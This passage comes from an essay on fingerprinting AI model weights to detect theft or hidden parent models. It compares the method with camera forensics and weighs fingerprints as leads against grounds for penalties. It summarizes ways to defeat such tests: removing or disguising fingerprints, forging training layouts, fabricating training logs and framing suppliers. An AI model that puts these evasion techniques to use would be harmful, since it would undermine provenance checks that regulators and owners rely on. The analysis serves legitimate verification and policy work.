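| Who can see enough to copy the trace? | Shown: anyone, if the thief imitates an open model | Shown: anyone who downloads the model to be imitated | Shown: anyone with the public software and a suitable chip | Argued: nobody, because a hash contains no pattern to estimate |
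| Does a copy carry leftovers? | Untested for disguised weights | Shown for copied layers, untested for trained imitations | Shown for AMD's rounding in one model, argued that an exact imitation has none | Argued: invented work would not match the recorded traffic |
| Does detection fail as the attacker's data grow? | Untested | Argued: the forger already has every weight, so more data would not help | Argued: the forger needs only a few numbers | Argued: practice on a replica would help more than data |
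| Does the verifier hold something the forger never saw? | Shown in one experiment: private prompts resisted an attack | Argued: no, if the whole test is public | Shown: no, the method is public | Argued: yes, the random choice of records |
| Does the threshold come from a suitable population? | Shown for unrelated models, untested for disguised ones | Shown in part: the catalogues are large but not random samples | Shown for 24 honest disclosures, untested for cheats | Untested: nobody has measured false alarms at full scale |
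| Has an adaptive attacker tried to beat it? | Shown: removal often works, and disguises fool tests of text | Untested for forged parents | Untested | Untested: no complete system exists |

Many of the answers supported by results favour the forger. The answers for an agreement on training look better, but they rest almost entirely on argument. In camera forensics, the triangle test also looked strong until people designed attacks against it.

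### Where the comparison with cameras fails

Anyone who has a file of weights can copy it exactly, so the copy contains none of the estimation errors that the triangle test detects. Comparing two identical files also can't establish who had the model first, so an investigator has to use outside evidence, such as a dated upload or a server log.

Camera examiners can also test the device itself. If Alice disputes a match, a court can order her to hand over her camera, and an examiner can take new pictures with it under controlled conditions. She cannot change its sensor's pattern to suit her defence. A model has no equivalent device. An examiner can send more queries to a suspect's service, but the suspect decides which model answers them. Examining the chips would not help much either, because every B300 can produce the same starting weights, and an ordinary chip keeps no permanent record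 of the models it has trained.

A developer controls how the trace forms by choosing the seed, the software and the data, and this is the most important difference from camera forensics. Alice did not make her camera's sensor, and a forged picture was usually taken by another camera, whose pattern may survive underneath. But if a developer training on Blackwell chips uses a Hopper layout from the start, the weights never contain a Blackwell layout for an examiner to uncover. Methods that look for signs of tampering assume that an untampered original once existed, which is not true in this case.

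That control also lets regulators require the developer to record training as it happens, which is practical because training a large model takes months and a great deal of equipment. Camera examiners had no such option, since no court could have required Alice to commit to her holiday pictures before she took them.

### Leads or grounds for a penalty?

Some argue that fingerprints are useful even if people can forge them. Chang and colleagues hold that similarity can justify further inquiry but does not by itself establish forbidden ancestry, and Cisco gives companies the same advice. Fingerprint checks need few resources, work on models that are already public, and require no cooperation from the developer.

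For example, suppose a company screens 1,000 models, 20 of which have a hidden parent, with a test that finds 94% of related models and wrongly flags 1% of unrelated ones. It will flag about 19 models correctly and 10 wrongly, leaving 29 suppliers to question instead of 1,000. If the publishers of half of those 20 models disguise them successfully, the company still finds nine, and the disguises add no innocent suppliers to the list. Someone could add innocent suppliers by framing them, but the company can discover this by asking for their records.

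The stricter position is that only records fixed in advance can support penalties. The designs for verifying an agreement support this position, since they rely on hashes that the operator cannot change later. Incentives are another reason for it. If a match can lead to a fine or a ban, more people will try to forge or avoid one, so a fingerprint that works well for screening may become unreliable once officials use it to punish people.

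But a date alone does not make a record trustworthy. The accusers in Liu and Zhang's attack on ownership tests had genuine timestamps, and a developer can commit to an invented training log. It matters more whether somebody other than the interested party made the record or can check it. The strict position would also leave authorities unable to act against most current violations, because thieves do not make such records and developers made none for the models already in circulation. Customs documents, server logs and archived copies can fill part of that gap, even though nobody created them to verify AI models.

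A better rule would allow a fingerprint to start a case but require other evidence for a penalty, and neither the accuser nor the accused could have fabricated that evidence. The amount required would depend on the standard of proof.

To open an inquiry, an investigator needs a match above a threshold tested on similar but unrelated models. The accused should get a chance to explain the match, for example by documenting a shared parent model.

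Civil courts commonly ask whether a claim is more likely true than not. In the first section's example, a match raised the odds of theft from 1:1,000 to about 1:9, after allowing for forgery. To reach even odds, the owner would need further evidence that is about nine times as likely if the theft happened as if it did not. A log showing that the accused had access to the weights might be enough.

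Criminal courts require much more. They do not put a number on reasonable doubt, but if a court wanted to be 99% sure, the further evidence would have to be about 900 times as likely if the accused were guilty as if they were innocent. It would also have to be independent of the fingerprint, since two tests that the same disguise can defeat count as little more than one. Severe trade sanctions arguably deserve a similar standard, because the harm to an innocent company could be just as hard to reverse.

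An agreement between states may have no court with the power to rule on disputes. The parties would have to settle in advance which records count, how many unexplained alarms justify an inspection and who decides whether a mismatch was an accident. They would also need to let hostile experts attack the whole system before relying on it.
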